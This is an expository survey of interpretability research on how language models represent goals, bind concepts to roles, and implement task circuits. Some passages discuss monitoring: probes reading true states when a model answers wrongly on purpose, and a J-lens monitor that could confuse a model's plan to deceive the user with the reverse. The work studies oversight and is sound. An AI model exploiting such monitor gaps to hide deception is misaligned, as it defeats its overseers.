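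One objection to the word "attitude" is that AI systems may have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires. Chalmers replies that researchers can use a broader notion that doesn't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. This avoids the dispute about minds, but researchers still have to decide which internal states of a language model count as goals, which is much harder than for a thermostat. Other philosophers consider the concepts of belief and desire too crude for science. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine them, but doubts that anyone can explain people or AI systems without something like goals and models.

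Another objection is that a full description of the algorithm would already predict everything the system does. Chalmers agrees that it would often predict better, but argues that people would struggle to understand it and that it wouldn't give the system's reasons or reveal general patterns in its behaviour. He also considers externalism, the view that what a state represents depends partly on the system's surroundings. If externalism is true, activations alone can't determine which proposition a system represents. He replies that researchers can take the surroundings into account, or settle for descriptions that depend only on internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

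Chalmers's long-term aim is thought logging, a running record of a system's goals and judgements, with probabilities where possible. The record would have to be selective, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He thinks no current method comes close. Probes usually need a known true answer for every training example and mostly cover states like belief. SAEs mostly find concepts instead of propositions. A model's written reasoning consists of propositions, but it is often incomplete or inaccurate about what happens inside the model.

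### Why more probes don't help

"The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts. Suppose a researcher has a perfect probe for each concept, and each probe reports only whether its concept is present. The probes would give the same list for both sentences: doctor, nurse, treating, past tense. Adding more probes of this kind, or making them more selective, wouldn't help the researcher tell who treated whom.

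Running the probes at each token would show that "doctor" came first, but word order isn't the same as role. In "The nurse was treated by the doctor", the nurse comes first, but the doctor is still the agent, the one who does the treating. The nurse is the patient in the linguistic sense, the one to whom something is done.

A researcher could also train a probe for a combination of concepts, such as "the doctor is the agent". This can work, but there are far more combinations than concepts. With 60 names and 60 countries, 120 probes cover the concepts, but 3,600 are needed to cover every pairing of a person with the country they live in. A second relation between people and countries needs another 3,600. A practical method has to read the concepts and then work out how they are combined. The representation of which entity has which property or fills which role is called binding.

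### Binding by multiplication

Let d and n be vectors for the doctor and the nurse, and let a and p be vectors for the roles of agent and patient. If a network simply added everything up, both sentences would give

d + n + a + p,

and nobody could recover who treated whom. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying each role by its filler, the entity that fills it, before adding. The tensor product of d and a is a table that contains every entry of d times every entry of a, written d aᵀ. The two sentences become

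T₁ = d aᵀ + n pᵀ

T₂ = n aᵀ + d pᵀ.

With d = a = (1, 0) and n = p = (0, 1), T₁ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while T₂ has its ones off the diagonal. In general,

T₁ − T₂ = (d − n)(a − p)ᵀ,

which is zero only if the two entities or the two roles have the same vector. To find the agent, a researcher multiplies the table by a. If a and p are perpendicular and have length 1,

T₁a = d (a·a) + n (p·a) = d.

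If the role vectors overlap, with a·p = 0.6, the result is d + 0.6n. The doctor still has the larger weight, but the result also contains some of the nurse, much like the interference between overlapping concept directions.

Tensor products are large, because fillers with 4,096 entries and roles with 10 need a table of 40,960 numbers. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, use a cheaper operation. They give each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1, and bind two concepts by multiplying their vectors entry by entry, so the result is no longer than the originals. The text "Denmark:krone = Mexico:peso" becomes

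y = denmark ⊙ krone + mexico ⊙ peso,

followed by a step that keeps only the sign of each entry. They then train a small network to turn a language model's activations into such vectors. Multiplying y by "denmark" gives "krone" plus a term that resembles no concept on the list, because each random vector cancels itself and is nearly perpendicular to the others.

This product doesn't depend on order, so doctor ⊙ nurse equals nurse ⊙ doctor. To show who treated whom, the method would also need vectors for the roles. Bronzini and colleagues train their network to output countries already bound to currencies, so the network might recognise the concepts and supply the pairing itself. Their main method translates activations into these vectors but not back, so, as they acknowledge, it can't test whether the language model uses the pairing.

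### Binding IDs

Language models seem to solve simple binding problems in another way. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave LLaMA-30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where each person lives. They propose the following mechanism:

1. The model gives each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, which doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair. Alice and France get ID 0, and Bob and Thailand get ID 1.
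2. It adds a vector for the ID to the activation at each name and each country.
3. When a question mentions Bob, the model looks for the country whose ID matches his.

For an entity e or an attribute c in pair k, the activations are then

h_e = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

h_c = f_A(c) + b_A(k),

where f stands for the content and b for the ID. This uses addition only, but the sums stay at separate tokens. If someone added up the activations of all four tokens, the pairing would disappear, just as it did with the doctor and the nurse.

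To test the mechanism, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two IDs by averaging over 500 texts with different names and countries. They added this difference to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second, which should exchange the IDs without changing the countries. They did the same with the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

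| Intervention | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 97% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing, because combining two interventions that each reverse the answers restores the original answers. The researchers also gradually swapped the position information of the two names, or of the two countries, in the activations. This had little effect, so the model wasn't simply matching the first name with the first country.

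Binding IDs from one task partly work in another. In texts with three pairs, erasing the IDs reduced accuracy to about chance, and adding back IDs estimated from the same task raised it to 88%. IDs from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 71%, but IDs from a task with longer biographical descriptions raised it to only 47%. Binding IDs are common, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

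### Propositional probes

If binding IDs show which concepts belong together, a researcher can use them to turn a list of concepts into propositions. An earlier paper, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), describes a probe for propositions in texts about beakers of coloured liquid. The probe picks the most likely contents of each beaker from all the possible ones. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead build each proposition from its parts. Their texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

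1. Train a linear probe for each domain (names, countries, occupations and foods). At every token, it reports one value from its domain or "none".
2. Run all four probes on the text and note where they find something.
3. For each country, occupation or food, compute how strongly its activation is bound to the activation of each name.
4. Choose the name with the highest score and output a proposition, such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

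Step 3 needs a measure of binding. To find one, the researchers took a text with two pairs and moved the IDs to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then added a vector x to one name and a vector y to its country, and subtracted both from the other pair. Let F(x, y) be the model's average probability of a correct answer. It starts at 0.5 and rises only if x and y match in the way that IDs do. The matrix of second derivatives,

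H = ∂²F / ∂x ∂y,

therefore shows which directions for names go with which directions for countries. The researchers kept the 50 strongest of 5,120 dimensions and scored each pair of activations by their weighted similarity inside that subspace.

They trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model, Tulu-2-13B, about each fact directly. The Jaccard index in the next table is the number of correct propositions divided by the number in either the output or the true set. "All correct" means the output matched the true set exactly.

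| Text | Asking: Jaccard | Asking: all correct | Probes: Jaccard | Probes: all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 | 97% |
| Stories | 0.98 | 93% | 0.90 | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 | 26% |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.49 | 7% | 0.99 | 98% |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0% | 0.68 | 9% |

If the domain probes find every concept but not which person each one belongs to, assigning everything to one of the two people would get three of the six propositions right, for a Jaccard index of 3/9, or 0.33. Feng and colleagues got the same index on the templates when they replaced their subspace with a random one, and 0.35 with a 50-dimensional subspace from distributed alignment search (DAS). With their own subspace the index was 0.99, and the increase is what binding adds to the list of concepts.

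Most of the errors in Spanish probably come from misidentifying individual concepts. Individually, the four domain probes found all the right values in 58 to 92% of texts. If their errors were independent, all four would succeed about 35% of the time, not far above the 26% in the table.

The last two rows suggest that a model can represent a text correctly even when it answers wrongly. That would be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't establish that the model has what Chalmers would call a belief. The probes recover what the text says about Alice, and the model could represent this without endorsing it. The probes also can't reliably recover negation, because the method infers the relation from the domain and treats any country bound to Alice as the country where she lives. "Alice has never lived in Laos" could well produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos), which is similar to the problem of telling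 "kill humans" from "don't kill humans".

The method also works less well with three people. Exchanging activations inside the subspace could still re-pair any two of them, but the similarity score didn't clearly distinguish the second person from the third. When texts gave people genders that went against stereotypes about their jobs, the probes were less biased than the model's answers, but still biased. Some of the bias may therefore affect how the model binds gender to occupation, not just how it answers.

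### Binding with several relations

A single ID per person isn't enough when a text gives two facts of the same type about someone. If José was born in Austin and now lives in Berlin, giving both cities his ID wouldn't show which is his birthplace. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies such texts in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. It assigns each city to a cell with two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation, counted in the order the text introduces them. If José is the second person, birthplace the first relation and residence the second, Austin is in cell (2, 1) and Berlin is in cell (2, 2).

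They used partial least squares, which ICON also uses, to predict both numbers from the activation at each city. Two to five dimensions were enough for a nearly perfect fit. Plotted in two dimensions, the activations formed a rough grid, with entities along one direction and relations along the other.

To test whether the models use the grid, Dai and colleagues asked questions that gave an example instead of naming the relation, such as "Sean goes with Perm, so José goes with what?" If Sean lives in Perm, the answer is Berlin, where José lives. They then moved the activation at "Berlin" across the grid. The model's score for "Berlin" was highest when the activation was in its own cell and fell smoothly as it moved away. Shifting the relation number at "Perm" in the question made the original answer less likely and the answer for the neighbouring relation more likely. Disturbing the grid directions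 lowered accuracy a lot, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

The grid's location differs between topics. A projection learned from texts about one topic often predicted the numbers poorly for another, but did much better after the researchers corrected for the average difference between the two topics' activations. The numbers may also represent more than positions in a list, since cities or jobs bound by relations with similar meanings had similar representations.

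On the test with gender and occupation, the method identified the right person 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. Dai and colleagues report that both figures are higher than those for propositional probes, but the comparison may not be entirely fair because the earlier figures came from a different model. The texts were also synthetic. The researchers could find the grid in real documents when the text resembled their training examples, so it is unclear how much ordinary text the grid covers.

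### Tracking every box or only one

All these methods look at several tokens. Studying a single activation would be more convenient if the model collected every binding there. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of every box, then describes some objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the".

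The researchers trained two sets of linear probes for 100 objects at the final "the". Global probes predicted which box an object was in, if any. Local probes predicted only whether it was in the box named in the prompt. The researchers scored the probes only on objects that the text mentioned, because nearly all the others are absent, which is easy to predict. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%), while the local probes reached almost 90% (chance was 50%). A third set of probes accurately predicted whether the text had mentioned an object.

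The final activation therefore contains something like a list of the objects mentioned, plus the contents of one box. The model doesn't seem to keep a running record of all seven boxes. It retrieves the relevant information from earlier tokens once the prompt names a box. A researcher who found only the list of objects at this token might conclude that the model had lost the information about which box held each object, although it could still have answered a question about any box.

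Sometimes the model itself doesn't fully combine the concepts. Tang and colleagues found that when a text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marks the jar as removed and then becomes less likely to answer "jar" for any box. Probes could read the combination of object, box and removal at both the jar's token and the box number. Erasing this information at the jar's token brought the jar back into the model's answers, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on answers about the jar. The model evidently uses a removal mark on the object alone, although its activations also contain information about the box.

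This shortcut works in the original benchmark, where no object is ever in two boxes, but it failed elsewhere, as the researchers predicted. When a text put the hat in Box 3 and then said to remove the hat from Box 0, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the mark corrected 66% of CodeLlama's errors and 59% of Llama's. So when a method finds "hat" and "removed" but no connection to a particular box, the model may not have made one.

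### The J-lens and who did what to whom

The same problem arises in practice with the J-lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to produce. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bag of Concepts?* that a model's plan to deceive the user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, so a monitor that lists only concepts would treat the two plans alike. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether their workspace also represents roles.

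Dawlah and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the only one of the three trained to follow instructions. Their sentences varied role and word order independently and used several constructions, including active and passive. The models could usually tell the roles apart. For example, given "The doctor was treated by the lawyer", one model assigned a 73% probability that the lawyer did the treating and 27% that the doctor did.

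For each sentence, the researchers split the activation into a part built from the 16 best-fitting J-lens directions and a remainder. They also projected the activation onto a random 16-dimensional subspace, since a small part of an activation might give low accuracy just because it is small. Linear probes then predicted whether a given person was the agent. The table shows the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence. Chance accuracy is 50%.

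| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder without the J-lens part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-lens part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The activation clearly contains information about roles, and almost all of it remains when the J-lens part is removed. The J-lens part did slightly worse than the random subspace. A plain linear probe might miss roles that the model stores as products, so the researchers also tried a probe that could multiply entries of the activation, but it didn't help.

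The high accuracies apply only to pairs of people in the probes' training data. When the researchers trained on two pairs, such as doctor and nurse, and tested on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to about 28% for the full activation and 32% for the J-lens part. Some failure is expected, because the correct label depends on which of the two people the researchers chose as the target, and the sentence doesn't reveal that choice for a new pair. This would explain accuracy near 50%, but not accuracy well below it.

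At the token for the person in question, where the target is clear, probes on the full activation were 59 to 64% accurate on new pairs, and probes on the J-lens part were 51 to 52% accurate. Probes on the random subspace were 58 to 71% accurate, and in Qwen they did better than probes on the full activation. The random subspace can't hold more information than the full activation that contains it, so the probes on the full activation probably overfitted with only three pairs. These results are also consistent with the J-lens part being a poor place to read roles, but they are weaker evidence that the models have one general representation of "agent".

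The researchers then tried to change the roles. They fitted a direction from derivatives of the difference between the model's scores for the two people's names. Pushing along it in Gemma-3-12B moved the answer to "Who treated someone?" by 0.94 towards one person, or 0.99 towards the other, in log-odds. But a direction built this way is closely related to the J-lens directions for the two names, and may simply make one name more likely. If it changed the binding, its effect should depend on who was the agent in the sentence. The effect depended on this no more than the effect of a direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence.

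This negative result is hard to interpret because the editing method also failed a check. When Dawlah and colleagues used it to try to swap one person's identity for another's, the relevant probability changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, below the 5 points they had required. They accept that the role edits may have been too weak to affect the binding.

More surprisingly, deleting the ten strongest J-lens directions at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered accuracy on role questions from 99% to 74%, while accuracy on questions about which person matched a professional cue stayed at 92%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size did almost no harm to binding, and the result held with two other versions of the lens. In Qwen, accuracy on role questions fell only from 79% to 77%.

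The result for Gemma-3-12B is better described as unclear, though the usual summary is that binding suffered in one model of three. Its accuracy on role questions fell from 88% to 74%, and the loss specific to binding was about as large as in the bigger Gemma. The researchers didn't count this result because accuracy on the comparison questions also fell, and the two kinds of question no longer met their requirement for equal difficulty. Deleting a random subspace also did some damage there.

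The readout therefore omits role information that the models have, and a monitor that uses only the J-lens list could confuse a plan to deceive the user with a suspicion that the user is deceptive. At least one of the models still seems to need the J-lens directions to bind concepts to roles, even though probes can barely read roles from those directions. Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is also trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show which difference matters, if either does. Testing the 27B model without instruction training would help. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders can state who is deceiving whom, but Dawlah and colleagues didn't test whether the descriptions get the roles right.

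## Whether a circuit belongs to one task

Researchers search for a circuit using one task and one output measure, and they usually test the circuit only on that task. A circuit can therefore pass all of these tests and still consist mostly of parts that the network uses for every task.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

A common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to", a model should continue with "Frodo". A researcher pairs this input x with a corrupted input x′ with the names swapped, so that the correct answer changes.

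Swapping in one component's activation at a time would show how much each component matters, but it takes a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all the effects together:

score of component c = (a_c(x′) − a_c(x)) · g_c.

Here a_c is the component's output, and g_c is the gradient of the output measure, such as the log-probability of "Frodo", with respect to a_c, averaged over several points between the two inputs. The components with the largest scores form the circuit.

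The choice of task determines both the corrupted input and the output measure in this formula. A component that sets the tense of the next verb would score close to zero here, even if it matters a lot in other sentences.

Researchers then usually check that the circuit is necessary (the model does worse without it) and sufficient (the circuit can do the task without the rest of the model). Suppose task A needs components 1 to 6 of a network, and task B needs components 1 to 5 and component 7. Each circuit is necessary and sufficient for its own task, but they share five components. Removing A's circuit therefore also ruins B, which researchers would notice only if they tested B.

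### Early evidence of reuse

In 2024, Merullo and colleagues compared the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium with the circuit for a task about the colours of objects, and found that 78% of the attention heads were the same. Other researchers found shared circuits for related tasks, such as continuing different kinds of sequence, and took the overlap as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, object that a component might appear in both circuits only because every task needs it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare tasks that have little in common.

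### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, and two discovery methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which computes the gradient differently.

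They ran everything at two levels of detail. At the component level, the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the neuron level, the units are individual MLP neurons, and each model has roughly 230,000 to 350,000.

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, keep the 10% of units with the highest scores.
2. Define the task's circuit as the units that appear for at least half of the examples.
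3. Measure reuse, the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
4. On 200 new examples, set the outputs of the task's circuit to zero and record the drop in accuracy. Necessity is the amount by which this drop exceeds the drop from removing a random set of units, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
5. Repeat the test with the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the drop from removing the task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing another task's circuit.

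| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits were consistent from one example to the next, but removing another task's circuit damaged performance on a task almost as much as removing its own. Neuron-level circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they covered only about 4% of what the method had selected for a typical example. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

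The near-zero gap for EAP-IG is weaker evidence than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG filled almost all 24 slots in each example's circuit with them. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average circuit contained 17 to 28 of the 28 MLP blocks, depending on the task. Removing that many blocks probably damages a model so badly that differences between tasks can't show. RelP chose fewer MLP blocks in Gemma, where its gap was 13 to 14 points in both versions of the model. In the other three models, RelP's gap was within about a point of zero.

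A finer test avoids some of this problem. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in the circuit for every example of a task. For each pair of tasks, they then separated the components that both circuits contained from those that only one contained. For every task except addition, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the components unique to one task generally hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition's own components accounted for 95% of its accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. So a component-level circuit can be specific to one task, but most of these tasks didn't seem to have one.

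Low consistency at the neuron level can also hide the important part of a circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers repeated the experiment with SAE features as units and got results similar to those for neurons. Removing the 256 features that at least half of the IOI examples shared left accuracy at 100%, while removing each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ from example to example. Averaging over examples had therefore removed the features that pick out the name, which the circuit was supposed to explain.

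The two discovery methods also disagreed with each other. Overlap is the number of units two circuits share, divided by the number in either. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average overlap of only 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. The size of the Gemma models explains part of the 0.56, since any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 have an overlap of at least 0.85. But the average was still 0.45 to 0.49 in the Llama and Qwen models. A component-level circuit may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

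### Three ways to explain the overlap

One explanation is that heads and MLP blocks are too coarse. If a block holds many features in superposition, two tasks can use different features in it, and the block will then appear in both circuits. The specificity of neurons and SAE features supports this explanation.

Another is that models do have general-purpose machinery. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the token that marks the beginning of the text, which isn't specific to any task. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared MLP blocks may turn tokens into useful representations and store general knowledge, but they didn't analyse the blocks.

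A task may also have several valid circuits, with each method finding only one. This could explain why two methods disagree about the same task, but not why circuits for addition and science questions share so many components.

### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the same task, mostly in GPT-2. Their units were edges, the connections along which one component's output reaches another. They required a circuit to do the task by itself, with every other edge set to zero. To find one, they gave each edge e a learned number l_e and trained these numbers to minimise

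L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The first three terms reward a circuit that does the task, has few edges, and leaves the rest of the network unable to do the task. The last term penalises edges that belong to a set R of edges found earlier:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ_{e∈R} σ(l_e),

where |E| is the number of edges in the network and σ(l_e) is roughly the probability of keeping edge e.

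For IOI, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both had perfect accuracy. Each used less than 4% of the network's edges, and the two shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the circuits shared about twice as many as expected by chance, although Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5 to 11%.

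This result is compatible with the heavy overlap that Li and Subramani found. GPT-2 has about 32,500 edges but only 156 heads and MLP blocks, so two circuits can use almost entirely different edges and still pass through most of the same components.

Chen and colleagues explain why several circuits exist. If the model's preference for "Frodo" is approximately a sum of contributions from many edges, any subset whose total is large enough gives the right answer. For example, if 100 edges each contribute 1 and the decision needs a total of 10, any ten edges are enough. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose them, and the 100 edges can be split into ten circuits with no edges in common.

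However, the model may not normally use all of these circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first IOI circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though about 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the few shared edges are very important, or the model's other edges interfere with the second circuit when the first is gone. In both cases, the second circuit works in isolation but doesn't work independently inside the full model.

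The shared edges matter for the task. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every IOI circuit, but those 11 alone could do the task with over 90% accuracy. Just three of them reached 86.7%. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP, then to a late-layer attention head, then to the output.

Removing any one of these three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The model evidently has other routes when one edge is missing, and some of those routes must use the remaining edges. When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, their search found no accurate circuit for IOI. But it did find accurate circuits without them after they split IOI into its two sentence templates, which differ in the order of the names. Whether the edges are essential therefore depends on whether IOI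 counts as one task or two, much as whether a domain such as news had been isolated depended on what counted as one concept.

The circuits found also depend on how the output is measured. Edge Pruning, another discovery method, can reward a circuit either for the right answer or for reproducing the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between IOI circuits from different runs was 0.06 when Chen and colleagues rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when they rewarded matching all the probabilities. This suggests that so many circuits fit partly because the measure isolates a single output, and that measuring several outputs at once rules out more of them.

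### When the same head plays different roles

A set of attention heads found for one task can include both general and specialised heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, studied prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true but irrelevant, and it makes a model more likely to answer "Tokyo". For each of 19 relations, they searched Llama-3.1-8B for 80 attention heads whose removal reduced this effect, then tested each set on all the relations.

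The researchers measured recovery, which is the gain in the model's preference for the right answer over the distractor, divided by the drop the distractor had caused. Sets of heads worked best on the relation used to find them, somewhat better than average on related relations, and slightly worse than average on unrelated ones. Average recovery was 1.40 for sets found on the relation being tested and 1.46 for a single set found on a mixture of all relations. The heads found most often in the separate searches reached 1.35 on their own, while rarely found heads reached only 0.08.

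These figures support shared machinery, but values above 1 mean that removing the heads did more than undo the distractor. Zheng and Shi also excluded the 80 shared heads and took the next 80 from searches within each family of related relations. These had an average recovery of 0.96. Two sets with no heads in common could therefore each undo most of the effect, which fits the view that a behaviour can have several valid circuits.

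A head that appears in two circuits may also do different things in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models three numbered facts about which points in a small network were connected, then asked whether the connection in Fact 1 or Fact 2 was present. They computed the average difference between the activations for these two instructions, then added it in an early layer when the prompt asked about Fact 1 and subtracted it when the prompt asked about Fact 2.

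In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit changed the answer on all 512 prompts where the two facts called for opposite answers, while random edits changed none. The researchers also measured how strongly two attention heads in each model responded to changes in each of the three facts. When the written instruction was to read Fact 1, the edit raised Fact 2's share of the response by 79 and 97 percentage points in Gemma's two heads, and by 69 and 92 points in Qwen's. The heads now responded mainly to Fact 2, although the weights and the written prompt had not changed.

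The effect that one head had on another changed too. Mohapatra and Bassett pushed the earlier head's activation in two directions and used the later head's responses to build a linear map from the earlier head to the later one, once with the edit and once without it. They then used the maps to predict what would happen when a fact changed. The map for the model's current state had 53.6% less squared error than the average of both maps in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen. The heads they chose also contributed little to the switch, since returning either one to its unedited output reversed at most 1.6% of the change in the model's preference.

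Overlap scores therefore can't show whether two tasks use a head in the same way. Li and Subramani's removal test can't either, because setting a head to zero removes everything it does. The tests with numbered facts cover only attention heads and very simple questions, so they don't show whether the MLP blocks that most of Li and Subramani's circuits share also change roles.

### Putting circuits together

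If circuits are real modules, we should be able to combine them. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) tried to build a system that identifies whole syllables by combining circuits from HuBERT, a speech-processing model. They started with 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detected whether a syllable contained its sound.

Combining two circuits by keeping every weight and edge that appeared in either one worked poorly, for two reasons. Some circuits kept 2 to 3% of a matrix's weights and others kept 15 to 20%, so the combined circuit behaved like the denser one. A weight that helped detect one vowel could also interfere with detecting another.

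To correct for density, Wei and colleagues multiply circuit i's part of each matrix by

t/d_i,

where d_i is the fraction of entries that the circuit keeps and t is the geometric mean of these fractions over the circuits. With densities of 2% and 18%, t is 6%, so the method multiplies the sparse circuit by 3 and divides the dense one by 3. To limit interference, it merges one matrix at a time and accepts a merge only if every circuit's score stays within 0.02 of its original value. It merges pairs of circuits first, then pairs of pairs, and keeps the merges that worked even if a later one fails for the same matrix.

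Together with a circuit that decides which of the two sounds comes first, the merged vowel and consonant circuits identified 64.8% of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0% when all 39 circuits ran separately. In the merged version, 99.5% of the matrices belonged to more than one circuit, and 30.3% belonged to all of them.

Wei and colleagues created the 99.5% sharing by merging circuits. It shows that the circuits can tolerate a lot of sharing, provided someone checks each merge against every circuit involved, which requires labels for all the sounds. It doesn't measure how much the original circuits had in common. Circuits that combine without interfering don't necessarily serve separate purposes, since features that don't interact can still affect the same concepts. The task is also fairly easy to divide, because a syllable here is just one vowel and one consonant. Circuits would be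 harder to combine for tasks in which one step depends on the result of another.

### Splitting the weights before choosing a task

All the circuit searches above begin with a task and use units that the architecture or an SAE provides. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the network's weights into simple parts before they choose any task. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix W as

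W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

so that the matrix acts on an activation h as

Wh ≈ Σ_c u_c (v_c·h).

Each part reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, so features in superposition can have their own parts. Parts of an attention matrix can also span several heads.

Many different sums give the same matrix, so the researchers look for a decomposition that meets four criteria.

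- The parts add up to the original weights. An extra term holds whatever the sum leaves out, and training keeps it small.
- As few parts as possible are needed for any given input.
- Any set of parts that includes the needed ones gives the same output as the full network.
- Each part does as little as possible. Having a single reading and writing direction keeps a part simple, and training also penalises parts that the network needs too often.

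A second neural network learns to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. Training then multiplies each part by a number m between g and 1, and requires the output to stay close to the original. A part with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be set to any strength from 0 to 1. Some values of m are random, and an adversary chooses others to damage the output as much as possible. Using this adversary is the main difference from an earlier version of the method.

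The adversary matters when parts cancel each other out. Suppose one part raises the score for "her" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once could miss them. If the adversary removes only one, the score changes by 3, so both parts have to count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were ever used to a meaningful degree. The model needed an average of 205 for each token. With all the parts, the model's prediction loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the parts that had any importance for each token, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Allowing up to eight times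 as many parts didn't increase the number in use, so the method doesn't seem to keep splitting parts into narrower ones, which SAEs often do when made larger.

Two of the parts, both in the second layer, support both the idea that heads are the wrong units and the idea that models have shared machinery. Together they make the model attend to recent tokens. Their weights extend over several heads, so a circuit made of whole heads would describe this behaviour badly. One part was necessary on 97% of tokens and the other on almost 100%, so both will appear in nearly every circuit. Finer units therefore don't make every part specific to a task.

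### How many parts it takes to predict "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched without an adversary for the parts needed for this prediction, and found six that form two pathways. One carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb and raises the probability of a pronoun.

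With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rose to 89.5%, higher than in the full model, so the six parts are sufficient by the usual standard. But when an adversary could restore any combination of the other parts, the probability fell below 0.05%, because the six parts can't suppress the pathways that would produce other words.

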